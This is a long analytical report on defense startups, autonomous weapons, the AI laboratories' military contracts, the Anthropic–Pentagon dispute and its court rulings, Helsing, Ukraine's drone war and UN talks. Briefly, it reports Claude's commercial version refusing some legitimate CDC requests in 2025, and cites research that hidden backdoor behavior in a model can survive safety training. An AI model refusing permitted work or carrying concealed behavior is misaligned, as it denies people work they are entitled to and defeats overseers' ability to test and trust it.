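There seems to be no public figure that allows a fair comparison of failure rates. A prime contractor that tests a missile ten times a year may have fewer failures than a startup that tests weekly, even if the contractor's missile is less reliable. The test office's reports would have been a natural source of comparable results.

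Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blames the bad press partly on competitors. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his prediction that established contractors will "fight dirty". They have a motive, but the drones crashed whether or not a rival encouraged the stories. The complaints about the drone boats came from Navy sailors, and Reuters also used an Air Force test summary and interviews with former Anduril staff.

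A better defense is that development tests are supposed to produce failures. That seems right for a new aircraft such as Fury but is less convincing for Altius, which Anduril had described as battle-ready and sent to Ukraine years before the Florida crashes. Troops who already have a weapon need to know how often it works. Anduril quotes the view that an "85 percent solution" today is infinitely better than a perfect one that arrives too late. This is sensible for a reconnaissance drone's battery life, but a weapon that identified only 85 percent of targets correctly should not be used near a town.

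### What the firms asked for

Anduril has publicly defended frequent testing. Luckey wrote that the company would not slow down in response to the criticism, and Chomsky's account of Anduril's reply contains no request for weaker standards or more test ranges. In its 2022 policy paper, Anduril called for competitions that reward performance over written proposals, which would require more trials. The startups' general campaign for faster purchasing puts pressure on test schedules, which is different from asking for lower standards.

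No public evidence shows that a defense startup asked Hegseth to cut the test office. In their letter, the legislators ask whether industry representatives helped decide which programs to drop from the office's oversight list, but their question does not show that any did. According to the letter, the Pentagon has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk, was involved in its internal review. This connects the review to Musk, whose company SpaceX sells to the Pentagon, but not to any request about autonomous weapons.

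There are other explanations for the cuts. Greg Zacharias, the test office's former chief scientist, and another former official suggested that the administration wanted to field new programs such as the Golden Dome missile defense system very quickly. "No testers, no failures," said Zacharias, who thought prime contractors would benefit. Hegseth had also promised to reduce bureaucracy across the department.

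Startups have mixed interests in independent testing. A company running out of cash would rather avoid a six-month test. But a young company with a good drone needs a way to prove that it is better than a famous contractor's, and its own videos are weak proof. If testers disappear, officials may rely more on reputation, which favors the prime contractors and perhaps Anduril over a company founded last year.

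The companies could provide better evidence without waiting for the Pentagon. In November 2025 Luckey asked followers on X whether Anduril should share more of what happens behind the scenes, and two days later the company posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing. The video was unusually candid for a weapons maker, but a count of flights, crashes and mistaken targets for each software version would be more useful to buyers, who could calculate an error rate from it.

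## Defense work, the AI laboratories and the meaning of safety

Defense startups write much of their own software, but since 2024 some have also used large language models from AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratories once avoided most military work, but by 2026 the leading American ones were supplying the Pentagon, and the remaining dispute was over two uses that Anthropic still refused to allow.

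### Project Maven and the Google protest

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people so that analysts could concentrate on the clips that mattered. Google supplied image-recognition software and helped the Pentagon use it. The company described the work as non-offensive, although identifying a truck in the footage can be the first step toward attacking it.

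Many Google employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following March. Days later, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people.

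The pledge was narrower than the letter, since it still allowed Google to sell to armed forces. It is also unclear whether the pledge would have ruled out Maven, because someone could argue that the principal purpose of labeling video is to help people understand it.

Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir took over much of the work, and The Intercept reported in 2019 that Anduril had a Maven contract too. The protest changed who did the work and what Google promised, but the Pentagon still got its software. The protest also removed a much larger competitor from a market the startups wanted.

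The protest fitted an existing complaint in Washington about Silicon Valley. Apple had earlier refused to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Christian Brose, now at Anduril, who wrote that officials took this refusal as evidence that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious". Companies that wanted military work could present themselves as more serious.

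### From bans to partnerships

The laboratories relaxed their policies within about a year of one another.

| Date | Laboratory | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept one on developing or using weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors, including Anduril and Palantir |
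| November 2024 | Anthropic | Offered Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir's platform |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Became Anduril's partner in improving defenses against drones |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to build weapons |

OpenAI's partnership with Anduril shows how a company can keep a ban on weapons and still work on a weapon. The two companies said they would help operators detect, assess and respond to drones in order to protect American and allied forces. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon by any ordinary definition, but OpenAI had started with an easy case. Drone defenses are the kind of weapon that worries people least, and they can often skip the Pentagon's senior review.

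Anthropic's arrangement with Palantir mattered more for targeting. Palantir was already accredited to handle secret data, and officers used its software every day. Anthropic could reach users who worked with classified data without getting its own accreditation or building its own software, and Palantir got a language model that could summarize reports and answer questions about its data.

Google explained its change in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. The startups had made the same argument for years. Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with a promise to weigh benefits against risks, so employees have much less to cite if they object to a particular contract.

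### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, is the best account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had been a willing supplier. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platforms permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

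In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon-wide AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei said this judgment came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought the law did not account for what AI makes possible.

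The demand for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 allows them with senior approval. A company that accepts the phrase also accepts whatever Pentagon policy may later permit. President Trump ordered the directive rewritten in June 2026, so a company that had signed in February could not know which uses it had agreed to.

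The Pentagon also had a reasonable complaint, because neither of Anthropic's limits has an obvious boundary. If an officer asks Claude to rank 50 possible targets and then approves the top ten in a minute, a lawyer could call this either human decision-making or autonomous warfare with nominal human approval. A commander would not want to learn during a battle that Anthropic interpreted the limit differently.

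### The ultimatum and the Pentagon's reasons

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause.

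Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

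Amodei replied publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

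Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. He made several claims, and the court record supports some of them better than others:

- **Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it in the middle of an operation.** The evidence contradicts this. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
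- **Anthropic wanted to approve operations.** Michael later traced this to a meeting in December, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, an officer under attack would have good reason to find it absurd. But the proposal concerned exceptions to two limits, and there is no evidence that Anthropic sought a role in any other decision.
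- **An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation.** The executive raised it with a software vendor, which Semafor identified as Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use.
- **Anthropic had become hostile in the press.** It had certainly argued its case publicly, as had Hegseth.

The government later dropped the first claim and argued that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behavior into a future version of Claude. This is a more serious worry, because the Pentagon's tests might miss such behavior. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that hidden behavior in a model can survive standard safety training. But the same is true of every laboratory's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

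The Pentagon's conduct also fits poorly with a real fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that each law gives the Pentagon a separate power to designate a supply chain risk, and that a different court hears challenges to each.

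| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the February 27 orders | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were unlawful | September 25: the designation was lawful |
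| Why the government acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misapplied a law about sabotage by adversaries. She pointed out that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised its work, and that no one had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

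The appeals court refused to pause the other designation in April, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the main ruling in September, a divided panel upheld the designation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

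The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the terms Anthropic refused, not to its speech. For other companies, Lin's ruling means that the Pentagon can stop buying from them if they refuse to allow a use of their products, but can't punish them for explaining why. The appeals court's ruling lets the refusal itself help justify treating a company as a security risk.

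Critics argue that the second ruling misread the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

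By early December, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other, and the Pentagon could still exclude it from sensitive purchases. Michael had said in September that 90 percent of the military's classified AI work had already left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

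The designation restricts contractors less than Hegseth's original post suggested. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that contractors could even use Claude under a general license to write software for military systems. A startup could therefore use Claude to help write a drone's targeting code without breaching the designation, even though the dispute began with Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons.

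Neither court decided how much autonomy a weapon should have. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only its right to refuse and to explain its reasons, and the Pentagon could still buy a different model for the same weapon.

### How the rest of the industry responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the break. Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

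OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. Its contract allows its models to be used for any lawful purpose, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little, because Pentagon policy doesn't always require such control and can change. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes.

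But OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearances. The cloud restriction may limit autonomous weapons more than the contract's wording does, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data center. A model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to drones that have a link. OpenAI accepted a looser rule than Anthropic but kept more technical control, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its strict rule.

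Defense startup leaders mostly sided with the government. Palmer Luckey of Anduril argued that elected leaders should set the limits. Alex Karp of Palantir warned in March that technology companies would invite nationalization if they replaced office workers and also refused to help the military. Karp acknowledged that Palantir was still using Claude at the time, and the company had to replace the model in software that American forces were using in the war with Iran. Palantir therefore also had a commercial reason to want a settlement.

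Many employees of the other laboratories took Anthropic's side. In late February, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the same two uses. Employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, later filed a brief in the Washington case. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's measures would "chill" debate among the people who best understand the technology.

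The 2018 Google protest ended a contract. There is no sign that the 2026 letter ended one, and OpenAI signed its agreement at about the same time. One reason for the difference may be that employees in 2018 were trying to stop their own company from doing something unusual. By 2026 every large competitor was doing military work, so managers could reply that if they refused a contract, another company would take it.

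### What the presidential memorandum demands of vendors

Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security turned part of the dispute into general policy. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House's summary of the memorandum, would also allow a company to disable a system with prior approval.

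Part of this rule makes sense under almost any view of autonomy. If Anduril could switch off the Army's drones during a contract dispute, soldiers might die as a result. A hacker who broke into the company might also be able to switch off the drones.

The rule is harder to apply to safety features. Suppose a company discovers that its latest update makes a drone mistake ambulances for missile launchers. The fastest response would be to disable target recognition on every drone at once. Under section 2(c), the company would have to get the government's approval first. A good contract could make approval possible within minutes by naming an officer on call and the conditions for an emergency stop. Without such a clause, the faulty software might stay in use overnight.

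The memorandum forbids a capability to prevent use, but it is also unclear whether a usage policy counts as one. On a narrow reading, Anthropic's policy would have complied, because it was only a promise by the customer. OpenAI's control over its own safety software looks more like the forbidden capability. On a broad reading, the memorandum would also forbid any contractual right to withdraw the product, because a court could enforce it.

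Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency can end a contract "for default", meaning the company is at fault, or "for convenience", which implies no fault. It can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

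The memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct. One refusal shouldn't be enough, since the text requires repetition, but a company that refuses the same use in three contract negotiations might not know whether that counts as one refusal or three. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that the policies will probably become contract requirements. Companies would then at least have written terms to follow.

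Officials could in principle use the clause against the startups too. The same policies require AI to be reliable and forbid unlawful surveillance, so a company whose drones repeatedly failed in the field might show the wrong pattern. But officials decide which patterns to pursue, and the recent dispute shows fairly clearly which ones they had in mind.

The memorandum also removed limits the government had set for itself. It rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and the accompanying guidance, which prohibited uses such as removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other policies may still rule out that use. EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

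### Two meanings of safety

People in this dispute use "safety" to mean two things. One is that a system reliably does what its authorized user orders. The White House memorandum uses this meaning when it asks for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives. The definition does not limit those objectives beyond what law and policy already require. The other meaning is that a developer limits what people may use the system for, even if it would work perfectly.

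The two meanings of safety lead to the same decision whenever a system isn't reliable enough. Suppose a model that picks targets for drones mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. An officer who cares only about reliability would keep it away from a town, and so would a developer with a rule against autonomous weapons. Most of Amodei's argument about weapons was that the systems weren't reliable enough, which may be why Hegseth could call it understandable.

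These reasons for the rule lead to different conclusions as the technology improves. If the error rate falls to 0.01 percent, far better than a tired soldier could manage, the officer has no remaining objection. A developer whose only reason was reliability should then drop the rule too, but one who thinks a machine should never decide to kill, or who fears what a government could do with an army that never refuses an order, would keep it.

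Anthropic gave both kinds of reason. It told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't ready, which implies that a later model might be. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict the company's founding purpose. This ambiguity probably weakened its position, because the Pentagon could answer the reliability argument by saying that its own testers should judge that, and the argument from principle gave Hegseth's complaint about a veto more force.

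Developers' limits can also make a system less reliable for people with good reasons to use it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A military doctor asking about nerve agents could have the same problem, and a refusal might lead to a patient's death.

A system that does whatever its user orders is only as safe as the user. Even the memorandum doesn't require complete obedience, since it defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective". The conflict is therefore over uses that are lawful but that a developer considers wrong or premature, and autonomous weapons are the clearest example.

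During the May hearing, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Washington judges meant this as a reason to let Hegseth exclude Anthropic, but they also came close to making Anthropic's own case. If a model is too unpredictable to trust when its maker is unfriendly, it is probably also too unpredictable to choose whom to kill, even if its maker cooperates.

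Defense startups mostly use "safety" in the first sense, as in Shield AI's flight-safety monitors. Shield AI also has a stated policy that humans decide on lethal force, which fits the second sense, but in a dispute like Anthropic's it would have far fewer civilian customers to fall back on than Anthropic does.

### Did the startups move the laboratories?

The main argument for the startups' influence is that they gave the laboratories access to military work. Palantir gave Anthropic a route to classified users, and Anduril gave OpenAI its best-known early work on a weapon. A laboratory that had to earn its own accreditation and learn how officers work might have waited another year or two before starting defense work. The startups had also shown that a company could sell to the military openly and still hire good engineers.

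The order of events counts against a larger role for the startups. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses 11 months before the Anduril partnership. Anthropic made exceptions for intelligence agencies five months before it announced the arrangement with Palantir. Google changed its principles without any obvious startup partner. Private talks may have come first, but judging by the public dates, the policy changes opened the way for the partnerships.

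Direct revenue doesn't explain much either. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was small for one of the world's largest AI companies. The threatened penalty was much larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. It said most of the loss would come from other companies that work with the Pentagon, which would have to stop doing business with it.

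Competition probably explains more of the changes in 2024 and 2025. Once one laboratory accepted military work, the others lost money and influence by refusing it, while the Pentagon lost little, as Google had learned from Project Maven. The startups were part of that competition, but so were Microsoft and Amazon, which had sold to the military throughout. Google's explanation for its change emphasized rivalry between countries.

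The evidence of government pressure in 2026 is unusually good because it includes a deadline, two explicit threats and a court record. No comparable evidence shows that Palantir or Anduril asked for the "any lawful use" clause. The closest is Semafor's report that the concern about Claude's use in an operation reached the Pentagon through Palantir. If the report is right, a defense company helped start the dispute, but Hegseth had his own reasons for demanding the clause and had already demanded it from every AI supplier.

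## Europe, Ukraine and the United Nations talks

The American firms and laboratories all sell to the Pentagon, so it is hard to tell whether their behavior is explained by their investors or by their main customer. Helsing has similar investors but mostly European customers. Ukrainian drone makers supply an army at war. At the United Nations, governments have argued over rules for autonomous weapons with little visible involvement from the companies.

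### Helsing's promise and its products

Three people founded Helsing in Munich in 2021 with the slogan "Artificial intelligence to protect democracies." They first used the Economist's Democracy Index to decide which governments the company could sell to, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies. The index proved too crude, partly because it doesn't measure the moral standards a country keeps in war.

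Helsing's *Dedication To Mission*, a statement on its website, now refers to "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for choosing customers. It does not list the guidelines or name any country the company has refused, so outsiders can't judge how strict the guidelines are. The founders make the final decision. Helsing's policy is still stricter on paper than that of Brandon Tseng of Shield AI, who would rather sell to some governments with different values than leave them to China.

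In the same statement, Helsing acknowledges, as few arms makers do, that a human in the loop may not achieve much. It writes that a person's ability to scrutinize AI depends on fatigue, mental workload, screen design and how reliable the AI seems.

Helsing has since moved from software toward complete weapons. When it unveiled its HX-2 strike drone, Helsing (2024) promised both "full human control and oversight" and swarms of HX-2s under a single operator. By July 2025 the drone could recognize targets by itself. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* reports that Helsing could also have let the software decide to attack, but left that decision to people because of its own ethical commitment and because Western armed forces demanded it.

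UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes how an attack works. The operator sends the drone a target's coordinates and description, for example a tank in position, and orders the launch. The drone flies to the area, finds the tank, and attacks once the operator confirms that it is the right one. Helsing calls this "on the loop", but requiring a person to confirm the target normally counts as "in the loop". The looser label may just be careless, or the company may want room to drop the confirmation later.

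It is less clear what happens if jamming cuts the link before the operator has confirmed the target. Meta-Defense (2025), a French defense publication, reports that an HX-2 without a link searches for the target, identifies it again and strikes, while an operator stays in or on the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true if the operator confirmed the target before the link failed. Otherwise, the drone must either abort the strike or make the final choice itself.

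Gundbert Scherf, Helsing's co-chief executive, has been categorical about this. "We do not build autonomous killer machines," he told Der Spiegel, adding that no machine in the company's system makes any decision, as quoted in osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*. Helsing's newer products make that hard to take literally:

- In September 2026 the company said that its AI pilot, Centaur, had repeatedly outmaneuvered human pilots in simulated air combat. The uncrewed jet it is meant for should first fly in 2027, according to ntv's *Helsings Drohnenjet düpiert in Simulation menschliche Piloten* (2026).
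- In October it presented CONTRA, which hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) describes as an autonomous air defense system against fast drones and cruise missiles.
- In November it introduced Clarity, software that maps enemy positions. An operator checks the evidence and must approve any transfer of a target to a weapon, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets*.

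A pilot in a dogfight makes decisions every second, so software that replaces the pilot must do the same. Scherf presumably means only that no machine decides to kill. Clarity fits that narrower promise well. An air defense system may need an exception, which would be easy to defend because ships' guns have long fired at incoming missiles automatically.

Helsing's stated limit on attacks has therefore changed less than its products. The company has also tried to change the debate. Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* reports Scherf's view that Europe dwells too much on the risks of AI and autonomy, and that restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness".

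### A condition on European money

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes to develop military technology together. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which created the fund, denies support to weapons that international law prohibits using, developing or producing. It also excludes work on lethal autonomous weapons without "the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in "strikes against humans". Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

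The British campaign group Article 36 (2024) points out that this is binding law, whereas the European Parliament's earlier calls for a ban were only resolutions. It is also stricter than the American directive in one respect, because no official can approve an exception. But it limits only what the fund may pay for, so a government can still buy an excluded weapon, and a company can still build one with its own money.

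Two phrases in the article can be read broadly. The first is "the possibility for". Suppose a company asks for €20 million to develop a drone with two modes, one in which a soldier approves each target and one in which the software selects targets itself. Because human control is possible, the drone would probably qualify, even if an army later used only the automatic mode.

The second is "strikes against humans", which doesn't make clear whether the exclusion covers a drone that targets a tank and kills its crew. If the phrase covers only weapons aimed specifically at people, most of what Helsing and its competitors sell falls outside the exclusion. But a strict official could count a strike on an occupied tank as a strike on humans.

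Enforcement may be weak as well. ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups opposed to the arms trade, says the legal and ethical checks rely mainly on applicants' self-assessments and calls them "basically a box-ticking exercise". ENAAT is a committed opponent of the fund, but it says several members of the European Parliament and the EU's ombudsman have also raised its complaint about transparency.

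The fund's exclusion does not automatically cover newer European schemes, which have their own regulations. The European Parliament's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2025) contains the agreed text of the European Defence Industry Programme, but it is unclear whether that programme repeats the exclusion. According to the law firm CMS, the programme will apply only until December 2027, although projects launched before then can draw EU money until 2033. Lawmakers will therefore soon have to decide again what conditions to attach to the money.

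The condition matters less to Helsing than it would to a university laboratory, because Helsing can raise enough money privately to do without a grant whose conditions it dislikes. The company develops weapons before any state has ordered them and has raised billions from private investors to do so, according to Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie*. In July 2026 it raised another $1.8 billion in one round, at a valuation of $18 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*).

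### Germany widens its idea of control

*Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing to build software linking aircraft and other systems, a project salvaged from a failed European fighter program. Because a large customer has more leverage, how the German armed forces interpret human control may affect Helsing's designs more than the fund's rule does.

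Germany's definition of human control over weapons is getting looser. In 2020 the government told parliament that a person must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, for the investigative outlet Correctiv, that the military's new AI policy instead states that human control is not the same as human interaction. The defense ministry still says that people make the decision to use force, but it would not say which steps of an attack a person must carry out.

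The ministry gave two examples of attacks that could proceed without further interaction. In one, a person releases a ship's defenses, which then fight off missiles, drones or attack boats. The other was suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers.

When the ship is shooting at missiles, it is much like the Phalanx gun. Suppressive fire is a larger step because it is aimed at places where people are. A supporter could reply that soldiers often fire this way without seeing anyone, so using a machine might be no less careful. That is a fair point about an isolated trench, but in a village somebody has to notice if a family comes out of a cellar, which a soldier who released the weapon ten minutes earlier can't do.

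No public evidence shows that Helsing asked for the new wording, and fear of Russia is enough to explain it. Scherf advised Germany's defense minister on procurement from 2014 to 2016, before Helsing existed. His complaint about European caution is consistent with the new wording but too general to trace in a policy document.

### What Ukrainian units wanted

Drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. When a drone fails, the unit using it can tell the maker within days and can switch to another type.

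Drones usually fail because they lose their radio link near the target, where they fly low and enemy jammers are close. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software steers the drone toward it for the rest of the flight. If jamming covers the last 500 meters, an HX-2 at its top speed of 220 kilometers an hour (about 61 meters a second) flies without pilot control for about eight seconds. A civilian could walk into the blast area in that time, but the software does not select a new target.

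Suppose a drone costs $500 and three in ten hit their targets, so each hit costs about $1,670. A $100 guidance module that doubles the hits to six in ten lowers the cost per hit to $1,000. Software that also finds targets by itself might add another $300 and raise the hits to seven in ten, but each hit would then cost nearly $1,290. A commander who considers only the cost of drones would therefore buy the module without the target-finding software.

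Autonomy may be worth the extra $290 per hit if people are scarcer than drones. Each strike ties up several people, and a unit that has lost half its pilots might pay that much to free some of them. The war therefore also creates demand for more autonomy, though more because of a shortage of soldiers than because of jamming.

Automatic target recognition can draw a box around a truck for a pilot to consider, or it can let the drone pick the truck without a pilot. CSIS describes target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine by mid-2026. Yet Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that Helsing's head of sales, Simon Brünjes, told journalists in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. Practice may have changed in the year between, or Ukraine may trust the function as an aid to a pilot but not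 in a drone that flies 100 kilometers from its operator.

Brünjes's remark is notable because he was selling the function. If he was right, an army fighting for survival wanted less autonomy than a venture-backed company was offering.

Delta, one of Ukraine's most important targeting systems, was started by volunteers without a company or investors. In 2016 they drew a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. They gradually added applications, and Delta now combines drone video, satellite images and reports from civilians. Ukraine's defense ministry said in August 2025 that Delta supported the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, EconoTimes reports. US forces using Maven struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

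Foreign startups have played a smaller part than their publicity suggests. In *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, Rozouvan reports Scherf's statement that Helsing had kept its commitment to create jamming-resistant strike drones for Ukraine. One result was the HF-1, for which a Ukrainian company builds the airframe and Helsing supplies the software. Calibre Defence reports that by July 2025 Helsing had delivered 1,950 of them and Ukrainian forces had used several hundred. That is well under 1 percent of what Ukraine now uses in a month.

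Helsing probably gained more from supplying the HX-2 to Ukraine than it contributed. It said it made no profit there, but it used experience from the front to keep revising its software, which it also uses in the drone it sells to the rest of Europe.

### How much autonomy is in use

CSIS researchers write that, "despite the marketing noise", nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike. They think Russia has come closest, with the V2U. But later in the paper they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. This second statement is less careful, and perhaps means that the V2U can pick and attack a target but still needs people for other steps.

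Campaigners against autonomous weapons, who have little reason to play down the danger, say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not been widely deployed, the Associated Press reported from Geneva in November 2026.

In Ukraine, a person usually picks the target and a machine finishes the attack. Most drones used this way would be semi-autonomous under the American definitions. Companies that cite Ukraine as proof that armies must let machines choose their targets are describing a practice that has been rare in the war.

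### Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions don't bind anyone. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 with 152 votes in favor, and a second a year later with 166.

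The talks moved further in 2026 than in most years. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported an agreed definition in September. The counts of supporters in October and November come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

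| 2026 | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Geneva | More than 70 states back a binding standard of meaningful human control or a close variant |
| September 5 | Geneva | Nearly 130 states agree on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons |
| October | General Assembly committee, New York | 163 states support a resolution |
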